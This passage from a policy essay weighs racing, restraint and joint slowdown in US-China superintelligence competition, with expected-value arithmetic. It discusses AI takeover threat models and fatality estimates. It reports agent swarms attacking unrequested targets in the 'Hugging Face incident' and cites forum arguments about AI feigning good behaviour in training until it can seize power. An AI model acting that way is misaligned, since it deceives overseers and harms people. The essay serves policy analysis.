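Even after counting the risks of a race, each side still does better by racing, because racing alone (4) beats joint restraint (3), and racing together (1) beats being left behind (0). Doubts about domination remove the temptation to race against a restrained rival, and the benefits of cooperation make restraint the better choice against such a rival. The last row is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion.

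Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave out two changes to the numbers that would help the case for restraint. If the winner probably could not dominate, being left behind is not as bad as race advocates fear, and the zero in the last column should be higher. If extinction is much worse than domination by a rival, the value of a two-sided race could fall below zero. Either change, if large enough, would make holding back the better choice even when the rival races.

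### Losing the race, provoking a war, losing control

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues sort the dangers of a race into three. The United States might lose, it might provoke a war, or everyone might lose control of AI. Race advocates emphasise the danger of losing, but they tend to treat it as a reason to race faster. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they add that it might start if it became convinced that the United States was, in which case the United States would have created the competitor it feared.

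Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could also lead to war even if nobody planned a preventive attack. Each side can count the other's planes and missiles, but it cannot count AI that way, and current methods of measuring what AI can do are unreliable. Both might therefore enter a crisis expecting to win, and one might not know that a cyberattack had already disabled part of its forces. A state that feared falling behind might also hand launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would raise the stakes in the dispute over the island, which could already bring the United States and China to war.

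None of this is certain. Rendall and colleagues also mention ways AI could make war less likely, for example by helping states monitor arms control agreements or by correcting leaders' misjudgements in a crisis. But even a modest increase in the risk of nuclear war is a serious harm, and race advocates should take it into account whether or not they believe AI could escape control. According to AI Frontiers, President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis escalating to nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even".

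Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of war undermines Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to build a large lead and use part of it for safety work. In their view, the United States could avoid a serious risk of attack only if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how far the American project had got, or thought it could still win. If China did not understand, there would be no race. Secrecy would probably fail, because other governments can watch for huge data centres, power use and the movements of leading researchers. That leaves a race so close that China still expects to win, which would give the United States no spare months for safety. The argument is strong if Chinese leaders would attack a project they expected to lose to. If they would hesitate, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, the United States might still get its lead and do the safety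 work.

Restraint can also lead to war, depending on who enforces it. In a 2023 article for *Time*, which Katzke and Futerman quote, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside a moratorium agreement was building one. He thought they should fear the resulting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium. Katzke and Futerman expect that the prospect of conflict would deter most states without any airstrikes, provided leaders understood how dangerous a race was.

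### The reply: restraint leaves safety to the least careful builder

Race advocates can answer that someone will eventually build superintelligence, and that if careful countries stop, someone careless will build it. Their opponents accept much of this reasoning. Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which many actors can each take a dangerous step, so the least cautious of them decides what happens to everyone. They cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, including several whose leaders dismissed safety concerns.

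The reply is strongest when a country stops alone and does nothing else, because that removes only the risk from its own laboratories. But racing is not an obvious remedy, because it adds another hurried project without stopping the careless one. For racing to work, the careful country would have to finish first, keep control, and then stop everyone else from building. That would require a decisive strategic advantage, so the reasons to doubt or fear such an advantage also count against this plan.

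Joint restraint is much less exposed to this reply. Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to hold back together and check on each other, so there would be no careless builder while the agreement held. They also think the checks need not be close to perfect. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. The final numbers in *Against racing to AGI* raise that threshold to one in three. Both thresholds come from invented payoffs, and a government that thought being left behind would end its country would demand much more confidence. Whether Beijing would race anyway is a separate question. The *Statement on Superintelligence* fits this joint version if governments adopt it together, but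 the reply applies in full if only one does.

The reply is weakest against Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that even careful builders would lose control. A government that believed them would gain nothing by winning the race, but it would have a strong reason to stop its rival, which is why Yudkowsky was willing to consider airstrikes.

Rendall and colleagues also recommend that countries research AI safety and give the results away, which a country could do alone. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, and a rival would probably use any method that worked. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would make the least careful builder more careful, which is what race advocates say they want. But the comparison is imperfect, because a method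 that keeps AI obedient also makes it more useful to its owner, while a lock does not make a warhead more useful. A hostile state that received such a method would be less likely to lose control of a superintelligence but better able to use one to dominate others.

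## The case for keeping a lead while slowing down together

Advocates of racing and of restraint each accept more of one danger to reduce the other. A third group thinks governments can avoid that trade-off. It wants democracies to stay ahead of China in AI and use their lead either to slow down or to bargain for limits on both sides. Aschenbrenner also wanted to use part of a lead for safety, but he would have raced almost to superintelligence first and offered China terms only once it had clearly lost. This group wants to slow down earlier and negotiate before either side has won.

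### How Dario Amodei came to favour a slowdown

The group's most prominent member is Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He began close to the racing side with the "entente strategy" of *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which relied partly on denying chips to rival states. He still put chips first in January 2026, when he wrote that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years, and that nobody should give Chinese AI "a giant boost" in the meantime (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In a paper about the competition in 2028, Anthropic hoped that democracies would by then have a "commanding lead" and so avoid a neck-and-neck race. It recommended tighter chip controls, faster adoption of AI, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its own system on the outputs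 of a stronger one.

In September 2026 Amodei made slowing down his main demand. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

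His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would raise legal problems, so they need government support.
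3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take longer to make each one safe. Amodei sets no fixed length for the slowdown, but he writes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

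According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of the lead that American companies hold over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He expects those projects to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. If they avoided an alignment failure, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. A Chinese lead would therefore raise the risk of both catastrophes. Amodei wants to keep the restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, but he also says global pacing "will require cooperation with China", as quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

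In November Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By his own rule, then, democracies could slow down by a year at most, and doing so would use up their lead. A two-year slowdown, which he also mentions, would require China to slow down too or the United States to have a longer lead. Amodei admits that some of his steps may be much harder than others, but he needs the hardest one to get most of the time he asks for.

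In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei says he thinks the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI and how societies govern it, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, a careful leader can lower the risk of loss of control while it continues to develop AI, and a government has a better option than racing or stopping.

He also proposed a law that, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would bar a much more capable model from helping to develop later models for its first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He still opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*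 (2026).

### Who accepted the plan and who rejected it

The heads of competing companies welcomed the September essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the essay's supporters, and reports that Altman agreed to let independent evaluators into OpenAI as well. Many of their employees had already gone further. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to the Washington think tank IFP, they called on the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. A government could want that capacity even if it did not intend to use it yet.

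Governments were much less friendly. KPBS reports that Trump called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The Chinese objected to the measures that would keep American companies ahead. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. Elliot Leavy sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

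People who want a ban rejected the plan for doing too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, answered the November essay by saying that laws were better than blog posts. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

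### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes a form of deterrence that does not rely on goodwill between the two countries. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin by spying on it and secretly spoiling its training runs, then attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. Because every state could expect this response, none would have much reason to try.

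A rival would have a motive to act even if it expected the project's owner to lose control of its AI. States could still compete in ordinary AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and want the United States to make more of its own chips.

The threat works only if each side can recognise a bid for dominance in time to stop it. Nuclear deterrence had an obvious trigger, the launch of missiles. A bid for superintelligence could begin as ordinary research in a data centre that also serves commercial customers, and the decisive step might be a better algorithm, which satellites cannot detect. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments explain in advance how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities. Both measures would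 make a conflict less deadly, but neither would help a government decide when to act.

Deterrence is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's plan. He wants democracies to have a large enough lead that they can slow down and still stay ahead, but under deterrence a lead that large could itself provoke sabotage.

### Limits that each side can check

Other designs replace the threat with inspection. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published one, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, and William MacAskill proposed an international convention the same year. In both, governments negotiate limits and then verify that everyone keeps to them.

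A cap on computing power is easier to verify than a limit on what models can do. Inspectors can count chips and measure how much electricity a data centre uses, but they cannot see a model's capabilities from outside. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, which makes sense for a domestic regulator that can enter a company and test its models. Between rivals, such thresholds would require China and the United States to let foreigners examine their most valuable systems. The embedded evaluators he proposes would do the testing at home, but nobody has shown that Beijing or Washington would accept evaluators from the other side.

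Researchers and officials could work on these problems before any treaty exists. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying compliance, so that a later government could choose to pursue an agreement.

### The US-China dialogue

Those talks exist, though they deal with smaller matters. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time he mainly wanted to keep powerful models out of the hands of "non-state actors". After a second summit, in Washington that September, both governments announced a regular exchange on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*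 (2026) reproduces their statements, which differ slightly, with the White House calling the exchange the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The next round was due in November. That month, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that work had begun and the two countries were setting up the channel, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

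Even the channel needs much preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents deserve a warning. He suggests an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might be one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

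Such warnings could stop an accident from turning into a war, but they don't limit what anyone builds. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that relations between the United States and China may not allow much more than the September results. He said China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

### Whether the leader can also make a bargain

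McGuire's remark suggests that a longer American lead would make China more willing to negotiate. Bauschard thinks it could instead provoke the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Amodei's critics call this a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and provoke the hostility they were meant to prevent. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage criticizing Amodei for never discussing it.

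The Chinese reaction to his essay gives the critics some support, since the *Global Times* focused on the "containment provisions". But the chip controls were already years old, and both summits produced agreements while many of the controls remained in force. Before the September summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that the two sides discuss chips in separate meetings to maintain a better atmosphere. The controls have not prevented talks so far, but nobody knows whether they would prevent an agreement on actual limits.

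The terms of a deal are a harder problem. The forum commenter alesziegler argues that China might accept an equal ceiling on AI for both countries but would be unlikely to agree to stay below the United States. Under an equal ceiling, the country behind keeps advancing until it reaches the limit, and the leader loses its advantage. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser whose letter to the *Straits Times* appeared as *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, recommends the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as a model because each side had something to lose. But those talks began when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles.

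Amodei could reply that equality is acceptable below a ceiling low enough to rule out a decisive strategic advantage. That is reasonable, but it means giving up the lead as part of the bargain. He could also offer to relax the chip controls in return for Chinese restraint, but his November proposals keep them in place and add limits on China's remote use of data centres.

### Whether a lead of months is enough

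The lead might last longer than the simple subtraction suggests if Chinese progress depends partly on copying. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, a charge that China's Commerce Ministry called groundless. If the agencies are right, slower American releases would leave less to copy. The newsletter essay *America First* raises the possibility that American laboratories could slow down together and keep most of their lead, though its author admits this is speculation.

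The essay also notes, however, that a company can delay its releases without slowing its internal work much. Such a delay would deprive copiers of material, but it would do little about an AI that escapes from the laboratory before release.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the measures safety advocates usually demand would set the United States back by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent in the race, compared with its tenfold advantage in computing power. That may well be right for tests and reports, but the estimate is little guide to the effect of a delay of a year or two, which is a much larger demand.

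### Whether anyone will slow down

A company can make the same argument about its American competitors as about China. Amodei puts the leading American laboratories only a few months apart, so each can say it would slow down if the others did. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for the race to slow down.

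Anthropic has since slowed down a little. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race. It also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. Häggström considers this pitifully short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic will go through six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and the level of capability that worries him. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in all, while the proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about as much as Amodei says is useful. Both totals are upper limits, because a company could carry on with older models while it waited.

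Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. This suggests that investors did not expect the company to lose its lead, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Amodei agrees that voluntary restraint is not enough, since one company that refuses could endanger everyone. He wants Congress to make the rules compulsory for all the leading American laboratories, so that none could use the others as an excuse not to slow down. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, suspects that incumbents would write such rules to keep newcomers out, although Amodei would exempt smaller companies. Under an American law, companies could still use China as an excuse, and Amodei's own rule allows this as soon as their lead runs out.

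## How bad would each outcome be?

Arguments for racing, restraint and a joint slowdown all depend on some ranking of the two catastrophes, but few advocates say how much worse they think one is than the other. The domination value, d, rates rival domination on a scale where loss of control is 0 and a good outcome is 1. If d is 0.9, domination is a tenth as bad as loss of control, compared with a good outcome. If d is 0, the two are equally bad, and if d is negative, domination is worse. Anyone who has scored the three outcomes on another scale can find d by subtracting the score for loss of control from the other two scores, then dividing the result for domination by the result for a good outcome.

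The slogan "Better dead than Red" implies a d below 0. The imaginary American government in Katzke and Futerman's example considers the two outcomes equally bad, so its d is 0. At the other extreme, if Compton would rather live under the Nazis than run more than a three-in-a-million risk of ending mankind, his d is about 0.999997, which treats slavery as almost no loss. He more likely meant that no political defeat compares with the end of mankind. Aschenbrenner doesn't say enough to determine a value, and Andreessen doesn't need one because he does not believe AI can escape control.

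### How many people would die

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seized practically all power. Averaging over the ways this could go, he guesses that about half of the people then alive would die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%.

He expects that an AI with total power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of building industry on a scale that could boil the oceans. But he thinks sparing humanity would very likely delay this expansion by less than a year and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for human survival might be enough. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a faint reason to spare people and, if it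 did, a 20% chance that this would not be enough, for instance because several AIs were competing too fiercely to slow down. That leaves about a 70% chance that people survive the expansion for this reason. He also accounts for deaths from the takeover itself, which could kill most of humanity or almost nobody, and for a small chance that the AI would actively want people dead.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. A reader who accepted the structure of his argument saw at most a 10–15% chance that an AI that took over would care even slightly about humans, because developers who had achieved that much would probably have prevented the takeover. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He doubts that industry would kill people while they stood by, because he thinks they would fight back.

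A conquering state would have more use for living subjects than a runaway AI would, although its war of conquest might kill many people. Suppose the conquest killed 5% of humanity. If only survival mattered, Greenblatt's figures would give a d of 0.9, because domination would kill 5 people in every hundred and loss of control would kill 50. If loss of control meant certain extinction, d would be 0.95. The dispute about how deadly runaway AI would be therefore barely changes d, though it does change how much is at stake. The kind of life the survivors would lead changes d much more.

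### Davidson's comparison

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares a person or small group using AI to seize the world with an AI seizing it for itself. He leans towards thinking that the AI would be the less bad ruler, though he labels the piece a rough research note.

Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI. Evolution favoured people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still rewards subtler kinds of selfishness. Developers can watch an AI far more closely and try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson finds today's systems "really nice and ethical", and he expects future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. But he admits that developers may increasingly reward superhuman systems for tricking them.

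But average people and average AIs do not take over the world, so Davidson asks what the people or AIs who seize power would be like. This at first counts against AI, because nobody knows much about what future systems will value, and their possible values range more widely than people's. Suppose five equally likely humans score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10 for the goodness of their values, and five equally likely AIs score 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The AIs are better on average, 6 against 5. But if only those who score 3 or less would seize power, the human who does so scores 3 and the AI scores 1.

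Davidson then partly withdraws this argument. Whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects the law and other people's property and freedom, and only somewhat on its long-term goals. An AI with excellent goals might take over to pursue them. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative and willing to accept correction, but only moderate evidence that they had given it bad goals. He also doubts that an AI would care about things that make no sense to people, because he thinks humans and AI systems learn much the same concepts.

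Conditioning on a takeover makes the human look worse too. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and Davidson expects the sort who would take the world for themselves to be self-obsessed, manipulative and lacking in empathy. A human ruler might also be sadistic or vengeful, which he considers much less likely in an AI. But many cruel people are cruel because they gain from it, and a ruler with unlimited wealth and nothing to fear would gain less from mistreating anyone.

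He also gives great weight to competence, since an AI clever enough to take over would avoid disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats. This only weakly supports his view, because he concedes that a human who followed AI advice would do equally well, and a human who had conquered the world with superintelligence would have plenty of such advice.

Davidson himself raises the most serious difficulty for his view. Developers now train AI to be helpful and kind, but they may train future systems mainly on tasks that a computer can score, such as writing software. That training would reward a drive to finish tasks and use resources well, and an AI governed by those drives might fill most of the future with things of little value to people.

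### The replies to Davidson

Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, disputed nearly every step of the argument in the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Several thought that good behaviour in training proves little about an AI's goals, because a sufficiently capable AI would behave well to earn the reward, whatever it wanted, until it had a chance to take over. Another reader pointed out that AI systems trained by trial and error often learn goals quite different from the intended ones, and saw no reason why those goals should make sense to people. When challenged, he agreed that an unintended goal need not be alien, and said he knew of no strong evidence that more complex systems would have stranger goals.

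The same critic argued that extinction is far more likely under an AI than under a human dictator, since almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. He thought most human desires are about other people, so even a tyrant who wants everyone to cower needs them alive. His opponent answered that every past ruler has needed other people, as Hitler needed his followers' cooperation, but a dictator with superintelligence could replace them with AI companions who were funnier, friendlier and more attractive. Even if the dictator kept a population alive, it would be so powerless that the outcome might be little better than extinction. The critic thought it would be enormously better, because people who survive can still hope for change. The value of d is well above 0 if the critic is right and near 0 if his opponent is.

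Other readers expected a human tyrant to do limited harm because he sleeps, grows old and dies, and his heirs might be kinder. He may also care little about distant parts of the universe, so life there could be quite good. Others replied that AI could end ageing and protect him from assassins, that a ruler bent on keeping power would not leave distant resources to free people, and that many people hold ugly opinions about how everyone else should live.

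In the most useful reply, the commenter evhub thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because the difficulty affects both how likely an AI is to take over and how bad its values would be if it did. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the risk of losing control is 5% if it is easy and 50% if it is hard. Then ten out of every eleven losses of control would happen in the hard case, where the AI's values would be worse. A government estimating d therefore cannot combine Davidson's hopeful picture of AI rule, which fits the easy case, with the high risk of losing control from the hard case. This raises d, which is probably positive for most people who worry seriously about losing control.

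Rival domination also differs from the takeover Davidson had in mind. A state that wins an AI race already has a government, a ruling party and millions of officials, and its leaders did not all gain power by trying to conquer the world. His argument about the character of usurpers therefore applies less strongly to them, unless one leader uses the same AI to free himself from everyone else.

### Life in a world run by the Chinese Communist Party

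One can reasonably argue that most people would have tolerable lives in a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party. Governments censor and imprison people largely because they fear losing power. If superintelligence made revolt impossible, and everyone knew it, the Party might let people say and do much more than it does now. Small drones could disarm anyone who tried violence, so the police would have less reason to look for dissent. Central planning has a poor record, but a superintelligence might manage an economy well enough to avoid anything like the famine of the Great Leap Forward.

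The optimism about repression is the weakest part of the argument for a tolerable future. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control just because they were secure, and permission to complain is worth little when complaining can't change anything. Minorities would fare worse than the average person. Their suffering counts for little in that argument mainly because they would be a small share of a vast later population, perhaps after the Party had forced them to assimilate. Someone who values freedom or diversity for its own sake will think this future much worse.

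Even if the optimists are right that life would be comfortable, the world could miss out on a great deal of moral progress. Over the last few centuries people have extended moral concern to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, often because someone was free to defend an unpopular idea. A single party that held power permanently could stop such changes, and later generations might never learn what they had missed. The loss would be largest if the future contained very many beings whose interests people do not yet take seriously, such as conscious machines. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's culture and has become far more liberal, which suggests that the trouble lies with the system of government. On this view d is positive, ranging from fairly high for people who care mostly about comfort to quite low for those who care about the best future humanity could reach.

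Tomás B. (2025), a citizen of neither country, asked LessWrong readers *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* and doubted that he should cheer for either. Erich Grunewald replied that American courts, voters and newspapers could restrain a government project or expose its mistakes, whereas Chinese censorship would hide them. Another commenter, sammyboiz, preferred China because he expected it to share the wealth from AI more equally than the United States has shared its gains over the last 50 years. Jackson Wagner replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and tells the young to "eat bitterness". Wagner also thought the repression in Xinjiang exceeded anything the United States had done to its own citizens.

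Wagner's best point in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* is that American voters would probably get a few chances to change direction between the arrival of AGI and the moment when the long-term future is settled, while Chinese citizens might get none. But if AI improves fast enough to give one state a decisive advantage, there may be no election in between.

### Whether tyranny could be permanent

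A conquest that people could undo within a century would be a disaster for those who lived through it, but it would take up very little of a future that might last millions of years. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year would have about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. Lock-in matters because it could bring the yearly chance of collapse close to zero.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that once AGI exists, a sufficiently powerful institution could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They do not claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution. Their argument has to show how it could avoid the ordinary ways regimes lose their purpose or their power.

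The first is forgetting. Laws and scriptures leave later readers to guess what their authors would have wanted in new situations. An institution could preserve AI minds that understood the founders' values and could apply them to new cases. It could keep these minds intact almost indefinitely by storing many digital copies and correcting errors.

The second is disloyalty. AI workers would have no reason to turn against the regime if their makers had solved alignment. Their values might still drift as they learned, but the regime could start up a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision, or let many copies vote. If that failed, it could forbid any thinking that threatened its principles, though this would end philosophy.

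Finally, the regime would be hard to overthrow if, as Finnveden and colleagues assume, it already dominated the world economically and militarily. It could watch everyone closely enough to stop them building powerful weapons or a rival organisation. It could also survive most natural disasters by keeping copies of everything in many places. The Allies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, but this regime would face no outside power, except possibly aliens.

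Ending aging would do much less by itself. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. They also cite Bryan Caplan's view that replacing old leaders was the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. If both are right, ending aging would not keep most dictators in power much longer, but it could prevent the gradual softening that made surviving regimes more bearable.

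The argument requires someone to solve alignment and then gain world dominance, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth and stagnates, which is also among the bleakest possibilities. An institution could secure itself for a few decades at first, then for centuries as its methods improved. Its subjects might therefore have some time to resist, but they might not notice when that time had run out.

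Lock-in lowers d because it would prevent the recovery that the critic hopes survivors could make. But human extinction and rule by an AI that nobody can dislodge are just as permanent, so permanence alone does not make domination the worse outcome.

### Suffering worse than extinction

A permanent regime could be worse than extinction if it kept people alive in misery. Davidson worries about sadism and revenge, and one of his LessWrong readers thought extinction could be preferable to rule by people willing to inflict severe suffering. Another reader listed motives people have had for hurting one another, including religious dogma, envy, deterrence, ideas of justice and the belief that suffering gives life meaning. An AI with goals unrelated to humans would have no reason to make them suffer.

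A small chance of such an outcome can make d negative. Suppose domination has a 90% chance of being half as good as a good outcome, worth 0.5, and a 10% chance of being terrible, worth −10. The average is −0.55, so domination is worse than loss of control even though it would probably be tolerable. If the terrible outcome were worth only −4, the average would be 0.05.

Nobody has good evidence for either figure, or for the 10%. Historical tyrants have tortured many people, but mostly to punish enemies or frighten others, and a secure ruler would need to do less of both. People also reasonably disagree about how much worse than death a life can be. Greenblatt points out that runaway AI might also do things to people that are worse than death, for instance if someone used them as hostages, though he considers this unlikely. Any such risk makes loss of control worse too, and so raises d. A negative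 d is defensible, but it requires a specific reason, beyond fear of a harsh dictatorship, to think that this rival would be cruel on a huge scale without any practical need.

### What the winner's own victory is worth

So far the scale has given every good outcome a value of 1. That is too high for victory by one's own country, which race advocates usually count as a good outcome. Katzke and Futerman warned that an American superintelligence could end American democracy, and much of the argument about permanent tyranny applies to any winner. The separation of powers works because a president depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers who can refuse to cooperate. If AI did their work, a president might be able to ignore courts and legislatures.

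*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* describes two ways this could go wrong. It uses an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that free societies survive in a narrow corridor between too much state power and too little. AGI could push a country out of the corridor towards a "despotic Leviathan", a state that sees and controls everything, or towards an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its authority to private groups with their own AGI. Either seems possible in an American race led by private companies.

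A small fall in the value of victory can change the decision. In one version of Katzke and Futerman's example, China is as likely as America to lose control of superintelligence. Racing then carries a 10% risk of loss of control and a 90% chance of American victory. Holding back carries a 2% risk of loss of control, an 18% risk of Chinese domination and an 80% chance that nobody builds superintelligence. If American victory and no superintelligence are each worth 1, Chinese domination (d) is worth 0.3 and loss of control is worth 0, racing has an expected value of 0.90 and holding back 0.854, so the United States should race. If American victory were worth less than about 0.95, holding back would be the better choice.

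If victory has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a dictatorship at home as bad as the Chinese one, victory is worth 0.93, racing scores 0.837, and holding back is better. The same is true of any chance above about 7%. If tyranny of either kind were worth −1, that threshold would rise to about 16%, because Chinese tyranny would also be worse.

The probabilities are invented, and holding back would not remove every threat to American democracy. Still, an advocate of racing who thinks that AI makes tyranny permanent has to explain why the United States would be exempt from that danger. Elections, courts and a free press partly answer this worry, but they protect less well against a leader who does not need other people's cooperation. The case for racing would be stronger if several institutions shared control of the American project before it succeeded, which would also make an American victory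 less frightening to other countries.

### Whose interests count

An American who cares only about Americans will consider Chinese domination bad, because Americans would be among its victims, and an American victory very good, and both judgements favour racing. A Chinese patriot who reasons the same way about American domination will also favour racing. So two governments that consider only their own citizens will each find good reasons to race, even though racing risks a loss of control that would kill people in both countries.

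The gap between the two possible winners is smaller for citizens of other countries, such as Tomás B. Suppose a Kenyan expects to have no vote under either, and values American victory at 0.5 and Chinese victory at 0.4. In the same example, leaving out the risk of tyranny inside America, racing scores 0.45 for her and holding back scores 0.872. She could accept everything race advocates say about China and still want the United States to hold back, because the most likely result of restraint is that neither power rules her country.

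If everyone now alive counts equally, d is probably high. Most people would survive a conquest, and many could live much as they do today, whereas half or more might die if AI escaped control. Aschenbrenner's fears about permanent rule carry less weight on this view, since most of the people who would live under it have not been born.

Counting future generations changes the comparison again, because the number of deaths then matters less than what kind of civilisation follows. If the Party's future achieved 10% of what a free one could, and a runaway AI's future achieved 1%, d would be only 0.09. If the AI kept enough human values to achieve 20%, d would be about −0.13, and Davidson would be right even if nobody were tortured. A lower d raises the break-even risk, the probability of loss of control at which racing and restraint are equally good, so concern for the distant future can favour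 racing as easily as restraint. That concern also makes it harder to assume that the racer's own victory is worth 1, because a free country would have to stay free for a very long time for that to be true.

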